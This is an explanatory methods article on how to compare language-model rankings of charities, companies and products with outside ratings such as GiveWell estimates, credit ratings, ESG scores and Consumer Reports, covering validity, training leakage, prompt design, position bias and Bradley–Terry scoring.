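# Checking language-model rankings of charities and companies against expert and market ratings

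## What the comparison is and what it can show

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box because the developers of the largest commercial models seldom release the training text. They usually give only a training cutoff, the date when that text ends.

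A language model will usually answer if asked which of two charities deserves a donation, or which of ten dishwashers will last longest. A researcher who asks enough of these questions can combine the answers into an order from top to bottom, called the *model ranking*. The charities, companies, brands or products in it are called *entities*. The model need not contain any such list. The ranking is a summary of its answers, and asking in a different way may give a different ranking. An *outside rating* is a rating of the same entities made independently of the model, such as a charity evaluator's estimate of lives saved per dollar, a credit rating, or a consumer organisation's test score. Researchers compare the two orders to see how closely they match, and then try to explain the match.

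One reason to check these rankings is that people ask chatbots such questions, though fewer do so than the publicity around AI shopping suggests. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, and a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), shows 42% using them to search for information. Fewer people use AI to choose what to buy. In McKinsey's *Shopping gets an AI assist* (2026), 19% of 4,008 respondents had used AI to discover or decide on brands, products or services. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reported in November on a Bank of America survey of holiday shoppers, in which 17% planned to compare prices with AI and 14% planned to get gift ideas from it. In the same survey, 72% planned not to use AI at all, up from 49% a year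 earlier.

Donors report even less influence. In the *Donor Trust Report 2026*, only 7% of donors said at the end of 2025 that AI summaries affected their choices, while 39% of those who look for information before giving named third-party organisations that rate charities. These self-reports may understate the effect, because a summary can determine which charities a donor hears of. Candid, an organisation that gathers data on nonprofits, reported that visits to nonprofits from search engines fell 35% between January and October 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and attributed most of the fall to AI overviews and chatbots. *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap* (Dunckelman and Pfeifer, October 2026) argues that AI is narrowing the ways in which donors find charities.

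Researchers have a separate reason to check, because some take a stable ranking as evidence of a latent preference, a standing tendency to favour some entities over others across unrelated questions. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that donation advice follows such rankings, though they think their results probably reflect associations learned in training. If a model's apparent preferences among charities matched an evaluator's published list, the simplest explanation might be that the model had learned the list.

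### Reliability and validity

The terms for judging such a comparison come from psychological and educational testing. Suppose a university sets an entrance test. If the same applicants take it again a month later and finish in nearly the same order, the test is reliable. If high scorers go on to earn good grades, it also has criterion validity, with grades as the criterion. Construct validity concerns whether the test measures aptitude for study or only the quality of the applicants' schooling.

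*Reliability* is how closely a measure's results agree when someone repeats it. Language models are often reliable in this sense. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between two films at a time from a set of 200. They repeated the exercise five times per model and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Each model's average correlation was between 0.83 and 0.93.

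A model can be reliable, giving the same answer every time, and still be useless. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers for a household earning $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. When the researchers asked it for the highest tax worth paying for a richer household, earning $100,000, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The yes votes at $3,000 do not fit those figures. Reliability is still necessary, because a ranking that changes at random from day to day cannot closely match a fixed rating.

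*Criterion validity* is how closely a measure agrees with an outside standard. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, divides it by timing into two types in its online index of concepts. *Concurrent* validity is agreement with a standard measured at the same time, and *predictive* validity is agreement with a later outcome. Comparing a model's ranking of companies with today's credit ratings tests concurrent validity, while comparing it with later defaults tests predictive validity. The predictive test is valuable for language models because today's credit ratings may already be in the training text, but defaults after the training cutoff cannot be.

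Alexander and Kling did not test criterion validity. In their branch of economics, which values goods that nobody sells, the criterion is whether people pay what they say they would, and a model never pays. Rankings of charities and companies are easier to check because experts or markets have already rated many of the same entities. Those ratings may be wrong, though, and they are only as good a standard as the work behind them.

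EPFL describes *construct validity* as how well a set of indicators reflects a concept that nobody can measure directly. The effectiveness of a charity and the quality of a brand are such concepts. Researchers establish construct validity by accumulating evidence, not from a single number. Alexander and Kling turn this into a practical test for language models, in which answers should change in the right direction when something relevant changes and stay the same otherwise. For example, a charity's place in a ranking by effectiveness should fall if the researcher adds to the prompt that its cost per treatment has doubled, but should not change if the researcher only lists the charities in a different order. Different measures of the same thing should also agree, which is called *convergent* validity. Claude Haiku 4.5's votes did not agree with the highest taxes it found acceptable.

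A measure may have these properties in one use but not in another. The California State Personnel Board, summarising the testing profession's standards in its selection manual, notes that anyone who uses a test for a new purpose has to justify that use, with new evidence if necessary. By the same rule, a model's agreement with experts about charities doesn't justify trusting its ranking of banks. Less obviously, agreement on well-known charities doesn't justify trusting its ranking of obscure ones.

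### Three explanations of agreement

Close agreement between a model ranking and an outside rating could come from sound judgement, absorbed consensus or lookup.

*Sound judgement* is the ability to rank entities correctly from evidence about them, without access to the published rating. The evidence might be trial results, company accounts or repair records, either included in the question or contained in the model's training text. A model with this ability produces roughly the same order as the evaluator because both assess the same facts competently.

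With *absorbed consensus*, the agreement arises because the training text contained the published ratings, or opinions that other people derived from them. The text need not include the evaluator's own table, since a few hundred newspaper columns and forum posts recommending the evaluator's favourite charities would have the same effect. Jee and Shaw's film study shows how strongly published opinion can line up with a model's choices. Their prompts gave only the title and year of each film, so any other information the model used came from training. A statistical model based on type of film, era and number of votes on the film site IMDb (a stand-in for *prominence*, or how much people write about, search for or mention a thing) accounted for about 40% of the variation in the films' standing. Adding the IMDb user rating raised that to 54%, and the rating was the strongest single predictor.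 Jee and Shaw infer that training text carries information about how people rate films as well as how often they mention them. That seems right, but a model that could judge films well for itself would presumably also agree with the ratings, so the correlation alone cannot show whether the model absorbed other people's opinions or made its own judgments.

*Lookup* happens while the model is answering. Many chatbots can search the web, and some services deliberately connect a search tool to a rating. Charity Navigator, a US charity evaluator, describes one that combines its ratings with a search engine from Giving Compass, so that a donor can ask in plain English for organisations helping homeless veterans. Agreement between that service and Charity Navigator would be expected, because the service uses Charity Navigator's ratings. Ordinary chatbots look things up less reliably. Consumer Reports,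 which tests products for consumers, found chatbot car-buying advice that mixed up model years and muddled its sources, some of which were pawn shops and cryptocurrency exchanges. When a model looks things up, its agreement with an outside rating mainly measures how well the search went.

Sound judgement and absorbed consensus can both be true of the same model, and even of the same answer, because the first is an ability and the second is an account of where a particular answer came from. An economist who has read a charity evaluator's report will probably repeat its verdict when a friend asks, but could perhaps have reached the same verdict from the underlying trials. Evaluators' reports also tend to include the evidence for their conclusions, so a model trained on them is exposed to both. The mixture may vary by entity, and a model may repeat the consensus on a famous charity but use something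 closer to judgement on an obscure one. Alexander and Kling point out an intermediate case, in which a model passes their tests by applying a well-learned rule of thumb, and the tests cannot distinguish this from a real weighing of the case. Researchers can partly separate these explanations, for instance by hiding the entities' names or by using ratings newer than the training cutoff.

How much the difference matters depends on who is asking. A donor who would be content with a charity that a careful evaluator has already examined loses little if the model repeats the evaluator's rating, because the donor still gets the benefit of the evaluator's research, in a more convenient form. The main danger is that the rating may have changed since the model's training cutoff.

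A model's agreement with existing ratings may not show how well it would rank an entity that nobody has rated. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar problem with using language models in place of human subjects in experiments. A researcher checks the model against people on some scenarios and then relies on it for others. If the checked scenarios were in the training text and the others were not, the model's average error on the checked ones will understate its error on the rest. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they call the condition that rules this out "No Training Leakage". The same condition applies to rankings. Suppose an evaluator has rated 30 charities and a model ranks them, on average, within two places of the evaluator's order. If the model absorbed the ratings in training, that average measures how well it retained them. Its ranking of the next 300 charities, which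 have no ratings to retain, might be nearly as good or close to random, and the result for the first 30 can't show which.

Hullman and colleagues also describe two situations in which leakage does no harm. In the first, the researcher has checked every case of interest, so there is nothing left to extrapolate to. This is roughly the position of a donor choosing among rated charities. In the second, the researcher defines the whole population in advance and checks a random sample of it. The average error then holds for the population even if the model has memorised some of the sample. Charity ratings rarely meet this second condition, because evaluators tend to choose charities that are large or look promising rather than sampling at random. Checks on new material are also rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, in which only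 one study had tested the models' predictions on new scenarios.

### Preferences and estimates

The comparison assumes that the model ranking and the outside rating are about the same thing, which depends on what the researcher asked. If the question was "Which of these charities saves more lives per dollar?", the model has to estimate something that has a true answer, even if nobody knows it exactly, and a good cost-effectiveness study can show that the model got it wrong. But suppose the question was "Which of these charities do you prefer?" and the model picked an opera company over a charity that hands out mosquito nets. No figure for lives saved per dollar would make that choice a mistake, because the researcher didn't ask about saving lives.

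The wording of the question can greatly affect a model's ranking. Jee and Shaw asked four of their models which of two films they preferred, which they liked more and which was closer to their taste. The three resulting rankings agreed well, with average correlations of about 0.85. But when the same models were asked which film they would recommend to a general audience, the new ranking correlated with the others at only 0.26 to 0.31. A researcher comparing these models with an outside rating of films could therefore find quite different levels of agreement after changing one sentence in the prompt.

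A preference can also shift for reasons unrelated to the entities. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured how strongly models associated the companies that train them with the idea of "good". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, favoured Google and Anthropic over OpenAI when it was told that it was a competitor's model, even though no fact about the three companies had changed. That measure is hard to interpret as an estimate of the companies' quality, so a poor match with their credit ratings would not count against it.

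Advice falls somewhere in between. Alexander and Kling cast the model as an adviser to a household because an ordinary person's inconsistent answers may only reflect the limits of human thinking, whereas an adviser who suggests paying less for the policy that achieves more is plainly mistaken. Similarly, if a donor tells a chatbot that the aim is to save as many lives as possible with $100, the recommendation is close to an estimate, and an evaluator's figures can show that it is wrong. If the donor only asks "Where should I give?", the aim is left open, and a model that suggests a local food bank may have misjudged cost-effectiveness or may have assumed the donor wanted something else.

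An outside rating can show that a model's estimate is wrong, but it can show that a preference is wrong only if the preference and the rating are supposed to track the same thing. The researcher has to argue that they are before making the comparison, and needs that argument whether agreement is high or low. If a model's stated preferences among charities correlate closely with lives saved per dollar, they may rest on an estimate of lives saved or on people's general esteem for the charities that evaluators recommend.

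## Choosing the outside rating

Raters set out to measure different things, so a model ranking and an outside rating may not track the same thing. Charity Navigator gives US charities between zero and four stars, largely for sound finances and governance. GiveWell, a US organisation that researches health and poverty programmes in low-income countries, estimates how much good an extra dollar will do. A solvent, well-governed charity that helps people in an expensive way could earn four stars from Charity Navigator but never get a grant through GiveWell. The table compares these two with other ratings that suit charities, companies and products.

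| Rating | What it measures | Method | Who pays | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's estimates | Good done per extra dollar, as a multiple of a benchmark | Researchers combine trials, surveys and cost data in a spreadsheet model | Donors | Dozens of organisations |
| Charity Navigator's stars | General soundness of the organisation | Scoring of tax returns and of information from charities | Donors | Over 230,000 US charities |
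| Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations | Which animal charities can do most with more money | Yearly review of a small group | Donors | About ten recommended charities at a time |
| Credit ratings | Ability to repay debt | Analysts study accounts and meet managers | Mostly the companies that get the ratings | Thousands of borrowers |
| Credit spreads | Extra interest that investors demand for lending to a company rather than a government | Bond trading | Traders, through their own bets | Companies with traded bonds |
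| Default records | Which borrowers failed to pay | Agencies log missed payments and bankruptcies | Buyers of the data | Mainly borrowers with credit ratings |
| ESG ratings | Environmental, social and governance record, often relative to the industry | Scoring of company reports, news and questionnaires | Mostly investors who subscribe | At least 8,500 companies for each large rater |
| Consumer Reports' scores | Performance in tests, and problems that owners report | Laboratory tests and surveys of members | Subscribers and donors | Thousands of products sold in the US |

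### Charity Navigator and Animal Charity Evaluators

In 2024 Charity Navigator asked Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, whether its 230,000 charities could be ranked by impact. Rethink Priorities concluded in *Impact ranking database* that they could not, at least with about one person to build the system. Studying the cost-effectiveness of a single charity is slow, and standardised sources such as tax forms contain too little information to replace such a study. The health charities alone numbered about 99,000 and ranged from the Against Malaria Foundation to Mini Magic Therapy Horses. For the arts, the researchers could not find a workable definition of impact. They also considered having a language model score the charities, and advised against it. That advice concerned the models of spring 2024, but a shortage of comparable information would hamper a better model too.

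The stars can therefore test whether a model recognises a well-run charity, but they are the wrong standard if the model was asked where a dollar does the most good.

Animal Charity Evaluators addresses that question more closely. It recommends ten charities but doesn't rank them, so a researcher can use its list to check whether a model favours recommended charities over others, but not whether the model ranks the ten correctly. A charity's absence from the list is only weak evidence against it, because the evaluator may never have reviewed it.

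### One GiveWell calculation

GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, published in December 2025, explains a $96 million grant from a year earlier for insecticide-treated nets in four African countries. Its example for Nigeria starts with a notional $1 million. Reaching one child under five costs $20.20, and 22% of those children would have slept under a net anyway. Each net protects for 1.2 years. Malaria kills 0.68% of young children a year, and the nets prevent 55% of those deaths. In rounded figures:

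- $1,000,000 ÷ $20.20 ≈ 49,500 children reached
- 49,500 × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 38,500 extra children sleeping under nets
- 38,500 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55 ≈ 170 deaths averted

GiveWell then puts a value on averting those deaths. Its unit is the doubling of one person's consumption for a year, and averting the death of a child under five counts as 116 units. Averting the 170 deaths is therefore worth nearly 20,000 units, or about 0.02 units per dollar. The benchmark, which represents giving cash to very poor people, yields a little over 0.003 units per dollar, so the nets are worth about six times as much per dollar.

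Saving young children's lives accounts for only half the benefits in the model, with 20% coming from saving older people's lives and 30% from higher incomes later in life. Together, these benefits bring the multiple to about 12. GiveWell then adds 53% for benefits and drawbacks outside the main model, and subtracts 4% for factors specific to the grantee and 15% for the chance that its money displaces other funders'. The final figure is 15 times the benchmark, or about $4,300 per life saved.

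GiveWell also gives a range for each input, from the 25th to the 75th percentile of what it thinks plausible. Varying the malaria death rate alone gives results from 7 to 22 times the benchmark, and varying the years of protection gives results from 10 to 19 times. Each of these ranges comes from varying one input, so the uncertainty in the final figure is presumably wider than any of them. When GiveWell made the grant, it required a programme to reach at least 8 times the benchmark. The minimum is now 6 times, according to a page updated in September 2026, where GiveWell calls its own numbers "extremely rough" (GiveWell, 2023).

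### Can GiveWell's estimates stand in for the truth?

The first reason to use GiveWell's estimates is that the alternatives are unreliable. GiveWell (2017) reproduces a passage by the philosopher Peter Singer about a charity that told donors a $10 net saves a life, although most children who get a net would have survived without one. In 2011 GiveWell checked a figure from a standard reference work on disease control and found errors that made it wrong by a factor of about 100. GiveWell's own estimates include delivery costs and allow for what would have happened anyway, and it publishes its calculations so that outsiders can find mistakes. Donors pay for the research through GiveWell's Unrestricted Fund (*Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*).

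GiveWell also adjusts trial results and does its own research. Trials of vitamin A supplements found that they cut young children's risk of death by 19% on average, but GiveWell expects a cut of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today. Before a $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced in August 2026, its researchers compared child deaths in nearby households on either side of provincial borders, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that net campaigns reduced malaria infections and child deaths overall. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100.

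However, the estimates can change a lot in a few years. In 2025 GiveWell began publishing "lookbacks", which re-estimate the effect of old grants using newer data. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers two programmes in Nigeria. New Incentives pays caregivers small sums to have children vaccinated, and GiveWell had expected a $17 million grant to avert about 4,300 deaths. It now estimates 7,900, mainly because the cost per child fell by half. For vitamin A supplements from Helen Keller Intl, the estimate fell from 2,200 deaths averted to about 450, because fewer children lacked the vitamin than expected and more would have received it anyway.

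GiveWell's lookbacks reversed the order of the two programmes. GiveWell had originally put vitamin A at about 24 times its benchmark and New Incentives at 11. In its lookbacks, it revised vitamin A to 2 to 11 times, depending on the state, and New Incentives to about 25. A model that learned the original figures would now rank the two in the wrong order, at least for those grants. The revised order may not hold for new donations either, because GiveWell chose locations more narrowly for its most recent vitamin A grant and puts that grant at 25 times the benchmark.

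The lookbacks are not counts of lives saved either. In a webinar, GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the programme director Alex Cohen called the original estimates "pretty noisy" and explained that the New Incentives review still extrapolated from an older trial. Staff also said in the webinar that only about a third as many people as expected had used water-chlorine dispensers that GiveWell funded. GiveWell says the charity's own monitoring missed this mainly because surveys departed from the written procedure. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025) also lists past mistakes in GiveWell's own models, including cases in which it failed to account for people who got the same help from other sources.

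Other objections concern values. GiveWell (2025) sets out its *moral weights*, the values it gives to different outcomes. Preventing the death of a five-year-old counts as 134 units, a newborn's as 84 and a forty-year-old's as 86. In early 2019, when the weights came from staff opinion, preventing an adult's death counted as 85 and a child's as only 48. GiveWell then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who put more weight on saving lives, especially young children's. GiveWell raised both figures to 100 and later adjusted them by age, using the views of about 70 large donors. It says it remains "unsatisfied" with the result.

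New surveys in 2025 did not settle the matter. In IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of Kenyan respondents said they would choose saving one more child over giving cash to any number of extra people. IDinsight could not tell whether they were expressing a moral conviction or refusing to engage with the hypothetical choice.

How much the weights matter depends on which charities the researcher compares. Doubling the value of a child's life raises the estimates for all the charities that mainly save children, and would probably change their order little. The weights matter more when the researcher compares these charities with ones that raise incomes. GiveWell says that doubling the weight on consumption could push some income programmes over its funding bar. So a model that ranks cash transfers higher than GiveWell does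 may have the facts right but give more weight to income.

GiveWell also rates funding opportunities, usually one programme in one country or region, rather than whole charities. GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, gives the average cost of saving a life through each of its four Top Charities: $3,500 for Helen Keller Intl, $4,000 for Malaria Consortium, $4,500 for New Incentives and $5,500 for the Against Malaria Foundation. GiveWell warns that the charity with the lowest figure isn't necessarily the best place to give. Two grants that it made to Malaria Consortium in the same month had estimates of $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo, a wider gap than between the highest and lowest of the four averages.

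GiveWell's figures are a reasonable standard for large differences. If a model is asked about good done per dollar and ranks a programme at 1 times the benchmark above one at 15 times, the model is probably wrong. The figures can't show that it is wrong to rank Malaria Consortium above Helen Keller Intl. Their coverage is also thin, since only 69 organisations received GiveWell grants in the year to January 2026, all of which had passed a demanding selection (GiveWell, 2026).

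### Credit ratings, spreads and defaults

The three main credit rating agencies, Standard and Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, grade borrowers on a scale from AAA down to default. One step, such as from AA to AA−, is a *notch*. A company usually pays for its own rating, which gives the agency a reason to be lenient. Critics emphasized this conflict of interest after the 2008 financial crisis, in which highly rated mortgage securities failed.

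The agencies agree closely but not perfectly. Golbayani, Florescu and Chatterjee (2020), in *A comparative study of forecasting Corporate Credit Ratings using Neural Networks*, compared the agencies' quarterly ratings of the same companies. The average difference was 0.76 notches between Standard and Poor's and Moody's, 0.75 between Moody's and Fitch, and 0.64 between Standard and Poor's and Fitch. When two agencies differed, they differed by 1.2 to 1.4 notches on average. These figures imply that any two agencies gave a company exactly the same rating only 41% to 48% of the time. Part of the difference arises because Moody's ratings tended to be about a third of a notch to one side of the other two agencies' ratings. A constant shift does not affect a comparison of rankings, since it moves every company equally.

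A model that lands within a notch of Moody's is therefore doing about as well as Fitch, but it may only be repeating an old rating from its training data. Golbayani and colleagues found that ratings stayed the same from one quarter to the next about 90% of the time, so repeating last quarter's rating gives the right answer about that often. Companies whose ratings have changed since the training cutoff are a much harder test.

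Credit spreads avoid the problem of who pays for the rating, because they come from investors risking their own money. They also move daily, while agencies can take months to change a rating. But a spread reflects more than the chance of default. Investors also want extra interest for a bond that is hard to sell, and spreads widen across the market when investors are nervous, so the researcher should compare spreads from the same date and from similar bonds.

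A default record gives the outcome that ratings and spreads are meant to forecast. But defaults are rare, especially among large, familiar companies. A sample of 50 household names might have none in five years, and then the record can't be used to tell a good ranking from a bad one.

### ESG ratings

ESG raters agree much less. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six of them and found correlations between pairs of raters from 0.38 to 0.71, averaging 0.54. They give a correlation of about 0.99 for credit ratings, which may be too high. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Peer Groups Matter*, cite a newspaper analysis in which one credit rating accounted for nearly 82% of the variation in another, a correlation of about 0.91. The same analysis put ESG ratings at 13%, a correlation of about 0.36.

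Berg and colleagues divided the ESG disagreement into three parts. *Scope* is disagreement about what to include, as when one rater counts political lobbying and another leaves it out. *Measurement* is disagreement about how to assess the same thing, as when one rater judges the treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by court cases. *Weight* is disagreement about how much each item counts towards the total. Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. An investor who reweighted one rater's categories to match another's would therefore remove little of the disagreement.

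More recent work finds that ESG raters also diverge because they commonly grade a company against others in its industry but define those industries differently. Kim and colleagues give the example of British American Tobacco, which Refinitiv classes with food and drink companies and MSCI with tobacco companies. In a simulation that kept differences in raw data small, such choices of peers explained about 30% of the divergence between industries' scores. Grading against peers can also mislead outsiders, since a tobacco company may score well because it compares favourably with other tobacco companies. A model asked which companies do most for society would probably rank the same company near the bottom, because it would be answering a different question.

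In *Unpacking the ESG Ratings*, Billio, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) compared four raters of European companies and found that they disagreed more on the separate environmental, social and governance scores than on the total ESG score, and most of all on governance. They suggest that governance is hard to score because much of the evidence is qualitative. Three of the raters relied mainly on public information, while the fourth, RobecoSAM, sent companies a questionnaire. Billio and colleagues' data end in 2021 and Kim and colleagues' data end in 2019, so neither study can show whether raters have converged since then.

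Raters also face commercial pressures. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 research finding that after a credit rating agency buys an ESG rater, companies that already pay the agency for credit ratings tend to get inflated ESG scores. A simpler risk is misreading the scale. Sustainalytics, another large rater, has reversed its scale, so a high number now means high risk. A researcher who missed the change would mistake agreement for strong disagreement.

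Nobody should expect a model to match expert ESG raters more closely than they match each other. If a model's scores correlate at 0.5 with MSCI's, it is doing about as well as another professional rater would, even though 0.5 may look mediocre. A correlation of 0.9 with one rater would be suspicious, since no pair of raters in *Aggregate Confusion* came near it. The most likely explanation would be that the model had learned or looked up that rater's scores. A model can match the average of several raters somewhat better than it matches any one of them, because averaging cancels some of their individual quirks. Statisticians also have a standard correction for unreliable ratings.

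### Consumer Reports

Consumer Reports buys the products it tests in ordinary shops, so that manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones, and it takes no advertising from them. It puts all the models of a product, such as dishwashers, through the same laboratory tests. These tests are good at showing how well a new model works but poor at showing how long it will last, so Consumer Reports also surveys its members about problems with products they own.

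The surveys have weaknesses that the laboratory tests don't. Members are not typical buyers, and a brand's reputation may affect which faults they notice or bother to report. By the time enough owners have reported on a washing machine, the manufacturer may have replaced it, so a reliability score for a new machine partly reflects the brand's history. Researchers should check a language model's answer about which dishwasher cleans best against the test results, and its answer about which will last longest against the survey. The overall score combines cleaning and reliability, so it isn't quite the right comparison for either question.

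### Making the choice

It helps to write the question for the model first and then look for a rating that measures the same thing. For example, default records or credit ratings can be used to check answers to "Which of these companies is most likely to miss a debt payment in the next five years?" Nothing in the table measures "Which is the best company?", so a correlation between the model's answers and any of those ratings would be hard to interpret.

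The entities also have to differ enough on the rating. Most of the companies that Golbayani and colleagues studied had ratings between A+ and BBB−, a span of five notches. If a researcher picks only companies from the middle of that span, their order depends on differences of a notch or so, which is about as large as the differences between agencies. Many charities will also tie on star ratings, which have only five possible values. A sample that deliberately includes weak entities is better, although the extremes may be easy for a model to rank.

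Every rating needs a date, and ideally the researcher keeps both the latest version and the one from before the model's training cutoff. GiveDirectly, for example, is a charity that gives money to poor households. GiveWell used to treat its flagship cash programme as a benchmark, with a value of 1. GiveWell now thinks the programme is three to four times as good as it previously estimated, and no longer uses it as the benchmark. A model that places GiveDirectly at the bottom may be repeating the older estimate.

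Researchers can test both the rating and the model against later outcomes, where these exist. Defaults provide the best test. GiveWell's lookbacks provide a partial one, since they replace guesses about costs and coverage with data but still estimate the deaths averted. No comparable test exists for a total ESG score, because no single later event shows that it was right. A researcher who has to use one should collect scores from at least two raters for the same companies, and report both how well the raters agree with each other and how well the model agrees with each rater.

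## Getting a ranking from the model

Once the researcher has an outside rating, they need a model ranking worth comparing with it. They make many of the important choices before the model answers anything.

### The list and the question

The list of entities should come from the outside rating or a public register, not from the model. A model that proposes its own list will probably name entities it would also rank highly, leaving out the weak ones that make a comparison informative. The name "Malaria Consortium" alone doesn't specify which of the charity's programmes the researcher means. A short description would settle that, but the ranking would then depend on how well the model uses the description as well as on what it learned in training.

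The question should match the outside rating and give a date and a unit if possible, as in "Which of these programmes would do more good with an extra $1 million this year?" Small changes in wording can change a ranking a lot, as Jee and Shaw found with films, and charity questions have the same problem. Asking several versions of a question that mean the same thing helps show whether the ranking depends on the wording. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) used four versions of each question and gave the options random labels because a model may favour an option for its label.

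### Four ways of asking

With *pairwise choices*, the model chooses between two entities at a time. Each judgement is simple, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the list's length. Thirty entities make 435 pairs and 300 make 44,850, before any are repeated.

A *full ranking* takes only one question, but it works badly on long lists. The models that Slama and colleagues tested could not process 72 entities in one question, so the researchers used 36. An entity's place in the list can also affect the answer. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) had models pick an answer from lists of up to 160 options. The right answers were spread evenly through the lists, but the models' picks shifted towards the start as the lists grew. A full ranking presumably has the same weakness, so the researcher should repeat the question with the list shuffled each time and average the results.

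To get *numerical scores*, the researcher asks the model about one entity at a time, requesting a mark out of 100 or an estimate of dollars per life saved. If the estimate is in the rater's own units, the researcher can check its size as well as the order. But scores can conflict with comparisons. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) told six models what a person wanted in a flight, apartment or hotel room. They asked for the most the person would pay for each offer, and also how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Each method implies which of two offers the person should prefer, and in 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers. Each estimate was an average of 15 answers, and more repetition would not remove such conflicts. Ford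 and colleagues had no human data, so they could not tell which method came closer to what people want. For a factual question, an outside rating could help decide which method is more accurate.

*Open recommendations* come from questions such as "Where should I give $100?" These questions are the closest to what ordinary users ask, but the answers cover only the names the model mentions. Studies of brands therefore record how often each brand appears and how near the top. An entity that never appears gets no rank, and the researcher cannot tell whether the model rates it poorly or it was rare in the training data.

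Pairwise choices are usually the best main method for comparing a model's ranking with an outside rating when the list has up to about a hundred entities. A full ranking can serve as a quick check. Open recommendations are suited to studying what advice people actually receive.

### Order, repetition, refusals and search

A model's choice between two options can depend on which comes first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent of the four, and in 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Across 27 runs in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), in which models chose between texts, position decided from 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

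Repeating the same question does not reveal whether the order of the options affects the model's choice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of political statements. When the researchers repeated 493 requests exactly, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the order changed nearly 9% of its choices. JEV favoured the second statement in one study and showed almost no overall preference for either position in another, so no fixed correction would have worked for both. Asking about each pair in both orders is safer, though order had little effect on the scores in that case, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two orders.

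Averaging results from the two orders cancels a bias towards one position, but it also makes preferences look weaker than they are. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 83% of the time where order made no difference, but only 63% of the time over all trials, because position decided most of them. Researchers should therefore report how often choices flip when the order is reversed, preferably for each entity.

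A high flip rate may also be a sign that the model has little information about an entity. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) followed the model OLMo-2 32B through its training. Early in training, when comparing people's birth years, the model picked whichever person came second in 72.5% of pairs. Late in training, when comparing the areas of countries, it answered most pairs correctly in both orders. The two tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but a model might well show the same bias toward the second option when comparing obscure charities.

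Repeating each comparison reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time. In five independent answers, B will still win the majority about 16% of the time. Such errors matter less for a whole ranking, because each entity's place depends on many pairs. An even number of repetitions is best, so that each entity in a pair can be listed first equally often. Slama and colleagues' study used five repetitions in alternating order, so one entity was listed first three times and the other twice, which leaves some of the position effect in place.

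Models may also refuse to choose between two entities. A researcher can require a choice, allow the answer "equal", or accept refusals and count them. Requiring a choice gives the most complete data, but if the model favors neither entity, its answer may reflect little more than the order in which they were listed. If "equal" is allowed, it should count as a tie only when the model gives it in both orders. With any of these options, the researcher should record refusals for each entity, because dropping them can leave some entities with far fewer answers than others.

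The researcher should deliberately choose whether to turn web search on. Running the ranking both with and without it shows how much of the agreement with outside ratings depends on searching. With search on, the researcher should save the pages the model opened, in case the outside rating was among them. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer can also change the conclusion, so the researcher should choose that setting deliberately too, and record both settings along with the model's exact version and the date.

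### From choices to scores

If every pair has the same number of answers, the researcher can simply count wins. The *Bradley–Terry model* is the usual method when some pairs have more answers than others, or none. It gives each entity *i* a positive score *s*ᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose a researcher asks about charities A, B and C, with 30 answers per pair, 15 in each order. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. Scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly:

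- A beats B: 4 ÷ (4 + 2) = 67%, or 20 of 30
- B beats C: 2 ÷ (2 + 1) = 67%, or 20 of 30
- A beats C: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%, or 24 of 30

Only the ratios matter, so scores of 8, 4 and 2 would work equally well. Real answers seldom fit a set of scores exactly, so a computer finds the scores that make the observed answers most probable. At those scores, each entity's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

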